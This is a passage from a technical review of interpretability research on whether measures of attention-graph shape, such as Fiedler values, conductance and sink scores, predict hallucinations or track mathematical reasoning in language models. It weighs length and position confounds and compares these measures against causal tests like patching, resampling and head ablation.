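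$$A_{ij}=2W_{ij}\ \text{ for } j<i,\qquad A_{ii}=W_{ii},\qquad A_{ij}=0\ \text{ for } j>i.$$

If the order of the tokens is known, averaging loses no information. An averaged weight of 0.30 between tokens 1 and 2 can only mean that token 2 gives 0.60 of its attention to token 1, because the mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. The mask also rules out the reversed pattern, which these measures can't distinguish from the original under the theorem.

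The next step replaces the table with eigenvalues or merge values, which loses both the direction and the order of the tokens. Both of the following patterns are possible with a causal mask.

| Pattern | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Merge values | Fiedler value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 2 and 3 both draw on token 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Token 3 draws on tokens 1 and 2 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.25 |

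In the first pattern, one token's information spreads to two others. In the second, one token combines information from two others, as a conclusion might combine two premises. Both graphs have a central token with two equal links, so they have the same shape.

A measure that keeps the order of the tokens can avoid this problem. Kushnareva and colleagues' templates keep this order for a few simple patterns, such as attention to the previous token. Dahlem and colleagues suggest comparing $M-M^{\top}$ with a template for the expected direction, which distinguishes a pattern from its reverse.

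### Claims that need more than shape

A Fiedler value or a cluster barcode can't by itself show that a model used the right premises, because attention to the wrong ones can produce the same result. It also can't show that the model combined its premises into a conclusion rather than copying one of them twice. Two models with similar results may still reason differently, since their value vectors may turn the same attention into different outputs. These limits also apply to Noël's suggestion that the graph tracks logical coherence. To support it, researchers would have to identify the tokens involved and test what the heads move between them.

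The shape of attention can also look normal when an answer is wrong. Dahlem and colleagues point out that errors in the value vectors can cause hallucinations without disturbing attention.

A measure of shape can still predict mistakes, as some detectors do. We can only tell from data whether the graph adds predictive information beyond simpler features of the text.

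## Whether the signal survives controls for length and other input features

A score computed from attention may predict false answers because attention reflects how the model processed them, or because false answers are longer or come later in a text. Researchers can test this by comparing texts that match on the suspected input feature, such as length, and checking whether the score still predicts false answers. Most of these tests concern hallucinations, so they provide only indirect evidence about mathematical reasoning.

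### Length as a predictor

Dahlem and colleagues calculated how well answer length alone distinguishes hallucinated answers from correct ones. Its AUROC was 0.96 on the benchmark HaluEval, 0.74 on the medical benchmark MedHallu and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. In HaluEval, almost none of the shortest answers are hallucinated, while about 99% of the longest quarter are. Any score that depends on length will therefore look very good on HaluEval.

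Many measures of attention do depend on length, even if a head ignores the content of the text. Suppose a head with a causal mask spreads each token's attention evenly over the tokens available to it. The $i$-th token then gives itself a weight of $1/i$, and the average self-attention in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1i,$$

which is 0.29 for 10 tokens and 0.05 for 100. Simple rescaling may not solve the problem. In GPT-2, one spectral measure had a correlation of 0.78 with length, and dividing it by $\sqrt n$ turned this into a correlation of −0.61.

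The cluster barcode has the same problem, since the sum and mean of its merge values together reveal the exact number of tokens ($1+2.05/0.683=4$ in the four-token example from earlier). AlMarri points out that a linear classifier can't easily use this identity, because it can't divide one feature by another. But it may not have to. For a head with completely even attention in both directions, AlMarri shows that every merge value is $1-1/n$, so the sum is

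$$S=\frac{(n-1)^2}{n}=n-2+\frac1n.$$

The sum is then 8.1 for 10 tokens and 18.05 for 20. On its own, it is almost a count of the tokens.

How much harm this does depends on the dataset. AlMarri took sentences from CoLA, a collection that linguists have judged acceptable or unacceptable, sentence by sentence. A classifier based on word and character counts was as useless on CoLA as the length-only classifier described earlier. On HaluEval, the same ten numbers per head would include a feature that separates the two classes almost perfectly.

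Using a fixed number of features doesn't stop the features from varying with length. Jalilifard and colleagues summarise each head in a few numbers, which they describe as independent of response length. But one of these numbers is the joint entropy of the head's attention. If a head has a causal mask and spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, this entropy rises from 3.8 nats for 10 tokens to 8.2 for 100.

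### Comparing answers of similar length

To remove the effect of length, Dahlem and colleagues sort the answers by length into bins that each contain the same number of answers. Within each bin, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from length and keep only the residual, the difference between the actual score and the line. They then calculate an AUROC for the residuals in each bin and average the results:

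$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{LC}}=\sum_b w_b\,\text{AUROC}_b,\qquad w_b=\frac{n_{+,b}\,n_{-,b}}{\sum_{b'}n_{+,b'}\,n_{-,b'}},$$

where $n_{+,b}$ and $n_{-,b}$ are the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in bin $b$. The weights are proportional to the number of pairs that one can form from a hallucinated and a correct answer. A bin with 50 of each has 2,500 pairs, while a bin with 95 hallucinated answers and 5 correct ones has only 475 and counts much less. Under this procedure, length itself scores about 0.50.

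They applied this to two measures of how easily a graph splits. Both treat each token as two points, one that attends and one that receives attention. The conductance of a split is the weight of the links that cross it, divided by the total weight of the links at the points on the smaller side. The conductance of the graph, $\phi$, is the lowest value for any split, so a low $\phi$ means that the graph has a bottleneck. The other measure, $\sigma_2$, is the second-largest singular value of the rescaled attention table from the previous section. The two are related by

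$$\frac{\phi^2}{2}\le 1-\sigma_2\le 2\phi,$$

so $\sigma_2$ is close to 1 when there is a severe bottleneck. Finding the exact conductance takes too long for large graphs, so they estimated it.

The models read answers supplied by the benchmarks instead of writing their own. Dahlem and colleagues summarised each answer by the average conductance of the quarter of heads with the highest values, the same average for the lowest quarter, and the standard deviation of $\sigma_2$ across layers. The table gives the length-controlled AUROC for the standard deviation of $\sigma_2$, and the AUROC for length alone for comparison.

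| Model | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Flan-T5, attention within the answer | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Flan-T5, attention from answer to question | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Length alone, without control | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

Controlling for length lowered AUROC by as much as 0.28, and by 0.13 for conductance in Pythia on HaluEval. Detectors that use hidden states lost about 0.09, while those that use the model's uncertainty about its next words did about as well as before.

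Some signal clearly remains after controlling for length. For Pythia on HaluEval, the 95% interval around 0.84 is 0.81 to 0.86, which length can't easily explain. The measures also work on five newer models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and three versions of Qwen2.5, with length-controlled AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.79 on HaluEval.

Dahlem and colleagues summarise the remaining signal as an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.84, but this range covers only their better results. For the older models, only 15 of the 45 reported combinations of measure, model and dataset reach 0.62. Of those 15, 11 are on HaluEval and none are on TruthfulQA. Results for the newer models also vary by dataset. A classifier that combined all three measures for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.72 on HaluEval, 0.61 on TruthfulQA and 0.55 on MedHallu.

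The best results are on HaluEval, where the control for length is weakest. Short answers there are almost always correct and long ones almost always hallucinated, so a comparison at equal length has to rely mostly on medium-length answers. Dahlem and colleagues call HaluEval the most confounded of the three benchmarks.

Dahlem and colleagues also used the labels to decide whether a high or a low score should count as a sign of hallucination. If a score had an AUROC of 0.40, they reported 0.60. The reported values therefore can't fall below 0.5, and a useless score will usually come out slightly above it by chance, so values such as 0.53 or 0.55 are very weak evidence. The researchers say their numbers measure the strength of a signal rather than the accuracy of a working detector, which would need 50 to 100 labelled examples to choose the direction.

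Controlling for length also does not control for other input features. The correct and hallucinated answers in a benchmark can differ in wording or authorship, as the valid and invalid proofs in Noël's study did. Attention was also usually not the best source of information. Dahlem and colleagues could compute features from hidden states for 11 combinations of model and dataset, and in 7 of them these features had the best length-controlled AUROC or tied for it.

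### Random graphs with the same degrees

Part of the remaining signal may come from a much simpler property of the graph, the degree of each token. In a head, each token's outgoing attention weights sum to 1, so degrees differ only in how much attention tokens receive. If the degrees alone predict hallucinations, the rest of the graph is unnecessary for predicting them.

Dahlem and colleagues tested this with null graphs, which are random graphs that share chosen properties with the real graph. They calculated a measure for the real graph and its null graphs, and expressed the difference in standard deviations of the null values. If the measure predicts hallucinations only because of the shared properties, this difference should not predict them.

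The first set of null graphs matched the entropy of the real attention, a measure of how evenly tokens spread their attention. On HaluEval, the AUROC of conductance rose from 0.69 to 0.77 for BERT and from 0.70 to 0.75 for GPT-2, and fell from 0.97 to 0.94 for Pythia. The evenness of attention therefore doesn't explain the signal. These results don't seem to control for length, since conductance in Pythia reached at most 0.82 with that control.

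When the null graphs kept every token's degree, the AUROC of conductance fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, close to chance, while $\sigma_2$ still had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80.

Attention patterns with identical degrees can have different values of $\sigma_2$, so $\sigma_2$ can contain information that degrees do not. If every token attends only to itself, the graph consists of separate pieces and $\sigma_2$ is 1. If every token attends equally to all tokens, the graph is as well mixed as possible and $\sigma_2$ is 0. In both cases, each token receives a total attention of 1.

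Dahlem and colleagues argue that conductance is still more than a degree statistic, because attention concentrated on a few tokens creates the bottleneck. That may be right as a description of the graph, but a list of how much attention each token receives would apparently predict almost as well as conductance.

The result for $\sigma_2$ is better evidence that the shape of attention matters, since $\sigma_2$ depends on which tokens attend to which. The evidence would be stronger if the same test had controlled fully for length. Dahlem and colleagues report that the gap between the two measures didn't differ significantly between short and long answers, but their test could have missed a real difference. They also note that null graphs can't rule out other hidden causes.

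### Simple statistics instead of topology

In AlMarri's grammar comparison, described earlier, four simple statistics per attention head scored higher than the cluster barcode on sentences from new sources, using 576 numbers per sentence where the barcode used 1,440. On sentences from the same sources as the training data, the statistics scored 0.639, the barcode 0.585 and BERT 0.599.

The barcode did worse by 0.070 on new sources, with a 95% interval from 0.140 worse to 0.001 better. The interval just excluded zero when AlMarri removed two of the 497 sentences because their annotations didn't match, so the result isn't firm.

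The interval is probably also too narrow, because the new sentences come from only six linguistic sources, one of which supplied 210 sentences. When AlMarri recalculated the interval for BERT's own score, resampling individual sentences gave 0.464 to 0.623, but resampling whole sources gave 0.290 to 0.673. AlMarri couldn't do the same for the barcode and the statistics because the records contained only their overall scores. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer topology, but it doesn't establish that topology is worse.

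### Attention sinks

For hallucinations in larger language models, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, propose an even simpler measure. The sink score of token $i$ is the average attention it receives from the tokens after it,

$$s_i=\frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T}A_{ui},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. Their detector, SinkProbe, keeps the largest few sink scores in each head and feeds them to a linear classifier.

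The paper also connects sink scores to LapEigvals, the detector that Binkowski had earlier helped to develop. With a causal mask, its eigenvalues are just the diagonal entries of the graph Laplacian, as explained earlier. In terms of sink scores, each one is

$$\lambda_i=s_i-A_{ii},$$

the sink score minus the token's attention to itself.

If LapEigvals worked because of sink scores, then sink scores alone should work about as well. Binkowski and colleagues tested this with four models on seven datasets, using the same type of classifier for almost all methods. The table shows the AUROC for Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters. "Self-attention" means the logarithms of each token's attention weight on itself, and "prompt share" is a method that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the response.

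| Dataset | Self-attention | Prompt share | MTop-Div | LapEigvals | Sink scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.797 | 0.841 | 0.813 | 0.804 | 0.811 |
| UMWP (mathematics) | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.847 | 0.876 |
| HaluEval | 0.797 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.831 | 0.849 |
| NQ-Open | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.765 | 0.787 |
| SQuAD | 0.749 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.777 | 0.790 |
| TriviaQA | 0.810 | 0.866 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.878 |
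| TruthfulQA | 0.798 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.821 |

Sink scores were the best method in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Their lead over the next-best method was usually less than 2%, and on GSM8K and TruthfulQA it was smaller than the variation between test runs. Their clearest loss was on UMWP with Llama-3.2-3B, where self-attention scored 0.809 and sink scores 0.757. Sink scores were not much better than the graph methods, but MTop-Div and LapEigvals, despite their elaborate theories about topology and information flow, were no more accurate than a simple average of attention weights.

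When Binkowski and colleagues forced the classifier to use as few features as possible, it kept only 1% to 4% of them. Most of the improvement came from including the top two to five tokens in each head. The top token was almost always in the prompt, typically the marker that opens the text, while the next ones were more often in the answer, especially for GSM8K. The classifier also tended to rely on sinks with large value vectors, which affect a head's output much more than the usual sinks. Binkowski and colleagues call the signal correlational and suggest manipulating sinks to see whether hallucinations change.

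Their comparison doesn't control for answer length. Only the number of features is independent of sequence length, although they describe the features themselves as agnostic to it. If a head with a causal mask spreads its attention evenly, the sink score of the first token is 0.33 in a text of 10 tokens and 0.05 in a text of 100. Length could therefore account for some of the AUROC of all these methods. The problem may be smaller or larger than on HaluEval, which has ready-made answers, because the models in this study wrote their own.

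### Signs that reverse

In Dahlem and colleagues' study, the link between conductance and hallucination reversed from one dataset to another, which shouldn't happen if good reasoning has one characteristic shape. On HaluEval, 47.5% of the hallucinated answers were in the third of answers with the lowest conductance, while on MedHallu, 45.1% were in the third with the highest. For Pythia, Cohen's d was −2.6 on HaluEval and +0.3 on MedHallu.

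They explain this with two kinds of failure. Attention can concentrate on too few tokens, which they think happens on HaluEval, or spread over too many, which they think happens on MedHallu. Conductance would be low in one case and high in the other, so they present the reversal as a successful prediction of their theory.

Length could also explain why the effect reverses between datasets, because hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones on HaluEval and shorter on MedHallu. A d of −2.6 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97, well above the 0.82 that remained after length control, so length probably accounts for part of the effect on HaluEval. Even within a single dataset, conductance kept the same sign across all length bins in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

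On HaluEval, attention was more one-sided, as measured by $G$, for correct answers in Pythia but for hallucinated answers in Flan-T5's decoder. Dahlem and colleagues suggest explanations for both results but describe them as untested. In the newer models, $G$ was much less useful for distinguishing correct from hallucinated answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.65 on HaluEval.

Jalilifard and colleagues found another reversal when they compared four models that wrote their own answers. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, most heads had more self-attention in hallucinated answers than in correct ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, most heads had less, though fewer of these differences were significant. Llama and Mistral also spread their attention more evenly when they hallucinated, while the other two showed little or no change.

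Jalilifard and colleagues nevertheless conclude that all four models share an impaired flow of context between tokens. They count both too much self-attention and too widely spread attention as forms of this impairment. Like the theory of bottlenecks and spreading, their explanation fits either sign, so it is hard to refute unless it predicts which sign a new model or dataset will show.

A trained classifier can handle different signs by learning them for each model. The one built by Jalilifard and colleagues had an AUROC between 0.735 and 0.853 and beat LapEigvals in 15 of 16 tests. The exception was Qwen3-32B on TruthfulQA with more random sampling, where it scored 0.735 and LapEigvals scored 0.752. Jalilifard and colleagues call Qwen3-32B their weakest model and suspect that its explicit reasoning steps make these features less informative. That would matter a great deal for the claim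 that attention tracks reasoning, but the evidence is thin, because the classifier averaged 0.784 across its four tests on Qwen3-32B and 0.788 on Mistral-7B, which has no such steps.

They also acknowledge that their features can't distinguish a harmful bottleneck from a harmless attention sink or from a gap in the model's knowledge.

### Moving a detector to another model

The shape of attention varies a lot between models on the same benchmark. Dahlem and colleagues measured conductance for splits between an earlier and a later part of the text. They proved that the conductance of a head with a causal mask and even attention never falls below 0.2. On HaluEval, 18% of the heads in GPT-2 fell below this value, compared with 51% in Pythia and 80% in Flan-T5's decoder. A threshold that suits one model will therefore often be useless for another.

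In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained the detector LapEigvals on answers from two families of models and tested it on a third. Its average AUROC over seven benchmarks was about 0.49 to 0.51 for each of the eight models tested, which is roughly chance level. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model, scored between 0.64 and 0.67 without any training.

Trained detectors that use hidden states did hardly better, averaging 0.50 to 0.52, so this failure isn't specific to attention. LapEigvals has a further handicap because its classifier learns a separate weight for each head, and heads with the same number in different models may do different jobs. The result rules out a ready-made detector of this type, but a measure that doesn't depend on head numbering might transfer better. Deng and colleagues' detector, which compares hidden states across layers and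 tokens, averaged about 0.79 to 0.83 on unseen models. This suggests that different models share some signs of hallucination, though the detector doesn't use attention patterns to find them.

### Word position in image captions

Models that describe images provide an unusually clear example of a misleading attention measure. They sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. Researchers had reported that the image provides less support for these hallucinated objects, because the model attends less to the image when it writes them.

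Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, examined captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 5,000 photographs. On average, the model attended more to the image for correct objects than for hallucinated ones. But its attention to the image fell as a caption went on, and hallucinated objects tended to come later. When they compared words at the same position, the model mostly attended to the image at least as much for hallucinated objects as for correct ones.

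Invented numbers show how this can happen.

| Objects | Share early in the caption | Image attention, early | Image attention, late | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 20% | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Hallucinated objects have a higher value than real ones in both the early and late parts of the caption, but a lower average overall, because most of them come late, where values are lower. This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

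The model also attends more to the image when it first mentions an object than when it repeats it, and it repeats correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. Once Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. So for attention averaged over heads and layers, position and repetition explain almost all of the signal, and both are easy to read from the caption without the model.

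Attention in individual heads still added something to the other features, but much less than an object's position and repetition in the caption did. Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector that combines all of these with the model's confidence, and used it to remove doubtful objects or to choose between possible captions. About half of the original captions mentioned an object that wasn't there. With the full detector, that share fell to an average of 19.4%. It was 22.0% without the attention of individual heads and 36.1% without position and repetition.

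### Stable patterns in individual heads

In *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for individual heads. They measured how each head divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output. No single measure kept the same sign across heads, models and tasks. For example, the measure of attention to the image changed sign between yes-or-no questions about objects and free captions.

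They then calculated how each head usually divides its attention for correct words and recorded how hallucinated words departed from that pattern. To control for position, they matched each hallucinated word with the correct word closest in position. The departures were very similar in separate halves of the data. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern across heads and 0 means no relation, the similarity ranged from 0.757 to 0.996 in four combinations of model and task. Removing the normal effect of position changed the results by only about 0.03.

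A linear classifier that used these departures had an AUROC of 0.904 to 0.985. The position control applies to the similarity between halves rather than to this AUROC, and it doesn't hold first mentions fixed, so part of the classifier's success could still come from the structure of the captions. But the repeatable departures are hard to explain by position alone.

These measurements depend on what kind of token receives the attention, which Fiedler values and cluster barcodes don't capture. They also depend on which head the attention comes from. When Wang and colleagues averaged the heads in each layer, the AUROC fell in every setting. It also fell substantially when they kept the sizes of the departures but shuffled them among the heads.

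## Whether attention agrees with causal tests of reasoning

If attention still predicts something about an answer after controls for length and position, that does not show whether the answer depends on the parts that received the most attention. To test this, researchers have to change part of the input or the reasoning, measure the effect on the answer, and compare that effect with the attention the part received.

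### A small model that learned number theory

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained small transformers to classify elliptic curves, which are equations such as $y^2=x^3+ax+b$, as rank 0 (finitely many rational solutions) or rank 1 (infinitely many). The input for each curve was a list of 128 numbers called Frobenius traces. The trace at a prime position $p$ depends on how many solutions the equation has modulo $p$, and the traces at other positions follow from these, for example $a_{22}=a_2\cdot a_{11}$. The models classified about 99% of curves correctly.

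A special token gathers the information for the classification. In 198 of 200 first-layer heads (four in each of 50 models), this token attended more to prime positions than to the others. That makes sense, since the traces at the primes determine all the rest.

Konda then tested single positions in one representative model by activation patching. The model runs on a rank-1 curve, but the vector at one position comes from a run on a rank-0 curve. With $\Delta$ for the model's preference for rank 0 over rank 1, the effect is

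$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{rank 1}}}{\Delta_{\text{rank 0}}-\Delta_{\text{rank 1}}},$$

which is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it moves the preference all the way to its value for the rank-0 curve. The table compares the average effect over 200 pairs of curves with the attention weight in one first-layer head.

| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
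| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect, but this head gave it less than 1% of its attention. Position 11 got about 10% but wasn't among the ten positions with the largest effects. Konda concludes that attention correctly shows that primes matter as a class, but not which primes matter most.

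The comparison probably exaggerates the mismatch. Patching a position affects everything the model does with it, while the attention weights come from a single head. Information from position 31 could reach the special token through another head, or through another position that attends to 31 first. A small weight can also move a lot of information if the value vector is long.

Patching can also understate a position's importance. The trace at 11 helps determine the traces at ten later multiples of 11, which the patch leaves unchanged, while 31 has only three such multiples. This can't be the full explanation, because 13 has eight and still had the second-largest effect. Konda also found a neuron that weights the primes almost exactly in proportion to $(\log p)/p$, as a known formula for estimating the rank does. That formula gives position 11 about twice the weight of position 31, so for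 these two positions it matches the attention weights better than it matches the patching effects.

### Resampling, focused heads and blocked attention

Reasoning models write out long solutions before they answer, so researchers can test individual sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) examined one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard mathematics problems, all written by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

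Their resampling measure doesn't require access to the model's internals. They let the model continue 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, and compare the final answers. From the first set, they keep only continuations that begin with a sentence of a different meaning, so that they don't compare a sentence with its own paraphrase. The importance of sentence $S$ is then

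$$D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{answer}\mid S\text{ replaced})\;\|\;p(\text{answer}\mid S\text{ kept})\,\big],$$

which is 0 if the sentence makes no difference to the answers.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It initially gets 20, using four binary digits for each of the five hexadecimal digits, but this is one too many because the first binary digit is a zero. In sentence 13, it proposes converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rises sharply. A common shortcut is to force the model to answer immediately after each sentence, but this doesn't reveal the importance of sentence 13 because the useful calculation comes later.

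The same continuations show how one sentence affects another. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place made it 39 percentage points more likely that a later sentence would begin the count.

To measure attention, Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's weights between every pair of sentences. They then calculated $a_j$, the average attention that sentence $j$ receives from sentences at least four places later. Kurtosis measures whether a few sentences stand out:

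$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_j(a_j-\bar a)^4}{\left(\frac1n\sum_j(a_j-\bar a)^2\right)^2}.$$

Kurtosis is 98 if one of 100 sentences gets all the attention, and 1 if half of the sentences get one amount and half get another. Bogdan and colleagues call the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads" and score each sentence by the attention it gets from them.

Kurtosis measures the shape of attention. It summarises in one number a head's whole attention graph, whose points are sentences, and like the Fiedler value it stays the same if the attention peaks move to different sentences. The experiment is therefore a rare comparison between a measure of shape and tests of what the reasoning depends on.

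Their blocking measure intervenes on attention. They stop all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer, and keep the text unchanged. They then measure how much the model's predictions change for the tokens of each later sentence.

These measures agreed only weakly. A sentence's receiver-head score had a rank correlation of 0.22 (1 means identical rankings) with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. If both measures are roughly bell-shaped, they put about 57% of sentence pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The effects measured by blocking had a correlation of 0.20 with those measured by resampling, which rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. In the hexadecimal problem, many of the sentences that blocking identified as important also had high receiver-head scores.

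Bogdan and colleagues consider the correlations between blocking and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking leaves out. But both correlations concern effects on later sentences, not the final answer.

They also acknowledge that a sentence's position confounds the receiver-head scores. In a solution with 144 equally long sentences, a head that spreads its attention evenly would give the first sentence about three times the score of the hundredth. A sentence's importance also varies with its position, so part of the correlation of 0.22 may come from position rather than from what the heads focus on.

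Attention does better at identifying which types of sentences matter. Receiver heads attend most to sentences that make plans, express doubt or check earlier work, and much less to calculations. Resampling also ranks plans and expressions of doubt above calculations, but it gives low importance to sentences that check earlier work.

### Removing the focused heads

Bogdan and colleagues tested the effect on answers more directly by removing heads. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 27.7% when they removed the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis (27% of all heads), and to 37.3% when they removed equally many other heads from the same layers, a statistically significant difference. When they removed 256 heads, accuracy was 48.8% for the high-kurtosis heads and 52.7% for the others. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

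The focused heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the experiment doesn't show that their focus is the reason. Removing a head removes everything it does, including anything besides attending to important sentences. Bogdan and colleagues also had to remove a large number of heads, which suggests that the model has many ways to replace them.

A short follow-up post, *exploration of counterfactual importance and attention heads*, tested whether removing receiver heads makes plan sentences less important, as it should if plans affect the answer through those heads. Instead, the plans' importance doubled. But the post covers one problem with only 12 continuations, and the importance of plans also rose when random heads were removed, so the result is weak evidence.

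### Different tests of which steps matter

Researchers in 2026 tested the importance of reasoning steps in other ways. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, delete one step at a time, keep the rest of the text, and record how much less probable each later step becomes. They fit the results with

$$\log P(y_t)\approx\gamma_t+\sum_s\alpha_{s,t}\,I(x_s)+\sum_{\tau<t}\beta_{\tau,t}\,I(y_\tau),$$

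where $x_s$ is a part of the question, $y_\tau$ is a step, and $I$ is 1 if that piece of text is present and 0 if it isn't. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the importance scores.

Researchers compared the methods by deleting the steps that each ranked highest and measuring how far the probability of a later step fell. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Bogdan and colleagues' blocking method achieved 84% to 97% of the deletion method's score, depending on the model. Blocking attention in only one layer achieved 35% to 51%, even with the best choice of layer. For three of the four models, this single-layer blocking did worse than asking a language model to rank the steps.

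Deletion has an advantage here because the scoring also works by deletion. It is unsurprising that blocking attention to a step in all layers also does well, since later tokens then get nothing from that step. The main difference from deletion is that the remaining tokens keep their original position numbers. Blocking one layer is more specific to attention, but Wei and colleagues used a crude version that skips most of the later layers to save computation. Neither blocking method ranks steps by their attention weights, so the results don't show how well a heatmap or a measure of attention's shape would do.

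In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) call a step important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. They remove steps one by one as long as at least four of five sampled answers are still correct and the shortened reasoning remains fairly probable under the model. They use gradients to estimate each step's influence on later steps and remove the least influential first. These gradients depend on value vectors and MLPs as well as attention.

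The gradient ranking left 18% to 31% of the steps, which was fewer than a random order left in nine of ten combinations of model and dataset. When a strong language model ranked the steps from their text, its ranking left more steps than a random order in all ten.

Nikankin and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise important steps from the model's activations (its internal vectors). These classifiers were right about 80% of the time or more, while the language model given only the text was right at most 60% of the time. Chance was 50%. They conclude that activations contain more information about importance than the text does.

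That conclusion needs some care, because a model computes its activations from the text. Classifiers worked about equally well on activations from other models that had only read the reasoning, so the information must be available to any capable model that reads the text, even if a language model without special training can't report it. Nikankin and colleagues didn't include attention weights in the comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether those weights contain the same information.

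Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define importance as a change in probability:

$$A=P(\text{final answer}\mid\text{text up to and including the step})-P(\text{final answer}\mid\text{text before the step}).$$

They estimate each probability from 50 continuations and count a step as consequential if it very likely changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice writes, in similar words, that its setup may contain a mistake. The first remark changes nothing. The second leads the model to a wrong sign and raises the probability of its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

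Only about 2% of the steps were consequential in a small model with its reasoning mode off. Language models had trouble finding these steps from the text, even after training on examples. On a score where 1 is perfect, trained models got 0.28 to 0.30 for solutions with a wrong answer and 0.065 to 0.10 for solutions with a correct one. Noise in the labels limits the achievable score to around 0.6. Du and colleagues criticise attention-based measures for lacking causal evidence, but they don't test any of these measures.

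The table compares the four definitions of importance.

| Study | What the researchers change | What makes a step important | How attention enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogdan and colleagues | Replace the step and let the model continue | Answers or later steps change | Weak agreement with receiver heads and blocking |
| Wei and colleagues | Delete the step and keep the later text | A later step becomes less probable | Blocking does well in all layers, poorly in one |
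| Nikankin and colleagues | Delete several steps and ask for an answer | The model no longer gets the right answer | No attention measure in the comparison |
| Du and colleagues | Let the model continue from before and after the step | The final answer becomes more or less probable | No attention measure in the comparison |

These definitions can disagree about the same step. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a certain logical expression correctly. Writing down the value of one part doesn't change the probability of the final answer, because the model would have got it right anyway. But the answer may still depend on that value once it is written, so deleting it could make the model fail. An attention measure that ranked such a step highly would agree with the deletion test but not with the probability test.

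Sometimes no step in a model's reasoning clearly changes its answer. Du and colleagues asked a small reasoning model about moral disputes and added an expert's supposed opinion to some of the prompts. Only 15% of the responses to those prompts contained a step that clearly changed the answer, compared with 58% without the opinion. Attention may still peak at some sentence in the other 85%.

### Changing the shape of attention on purpose

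None of these studies sets the topology or spectrum of a trained model's attention to a chosen value and measures the effect on reasoning. Noël mentions a causal ablation in the abstract but doesn't describe one in the published paper. Bogdan and colleagues come closest by selecting heads based on the shape of their attention, but they then remove the heads instead of reshaping their attention.

Qiu and colleagues' gates and Draye and colleagues' sparse training greatly changed the shape of attention, with little harm to the models. But the rest of each model could adapt during training, so these results don't show how a given model depends on the shape it already has.

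An experiment on a trained model is difficult because the shape of attention can affect an answer only by changing the information that heads move. The earlier three-token example shows the problem if we add a pattern with a higher Fiedler value. As before, the value vectors of the first two tokens are either opposite, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), or both (1, 0).

| Attention of the third token | Fiedler value | Output, opposite value vectors | Output, equal value vectors |
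|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), original | 0.39 | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.60 | (0, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.39 | (−0.6, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) |

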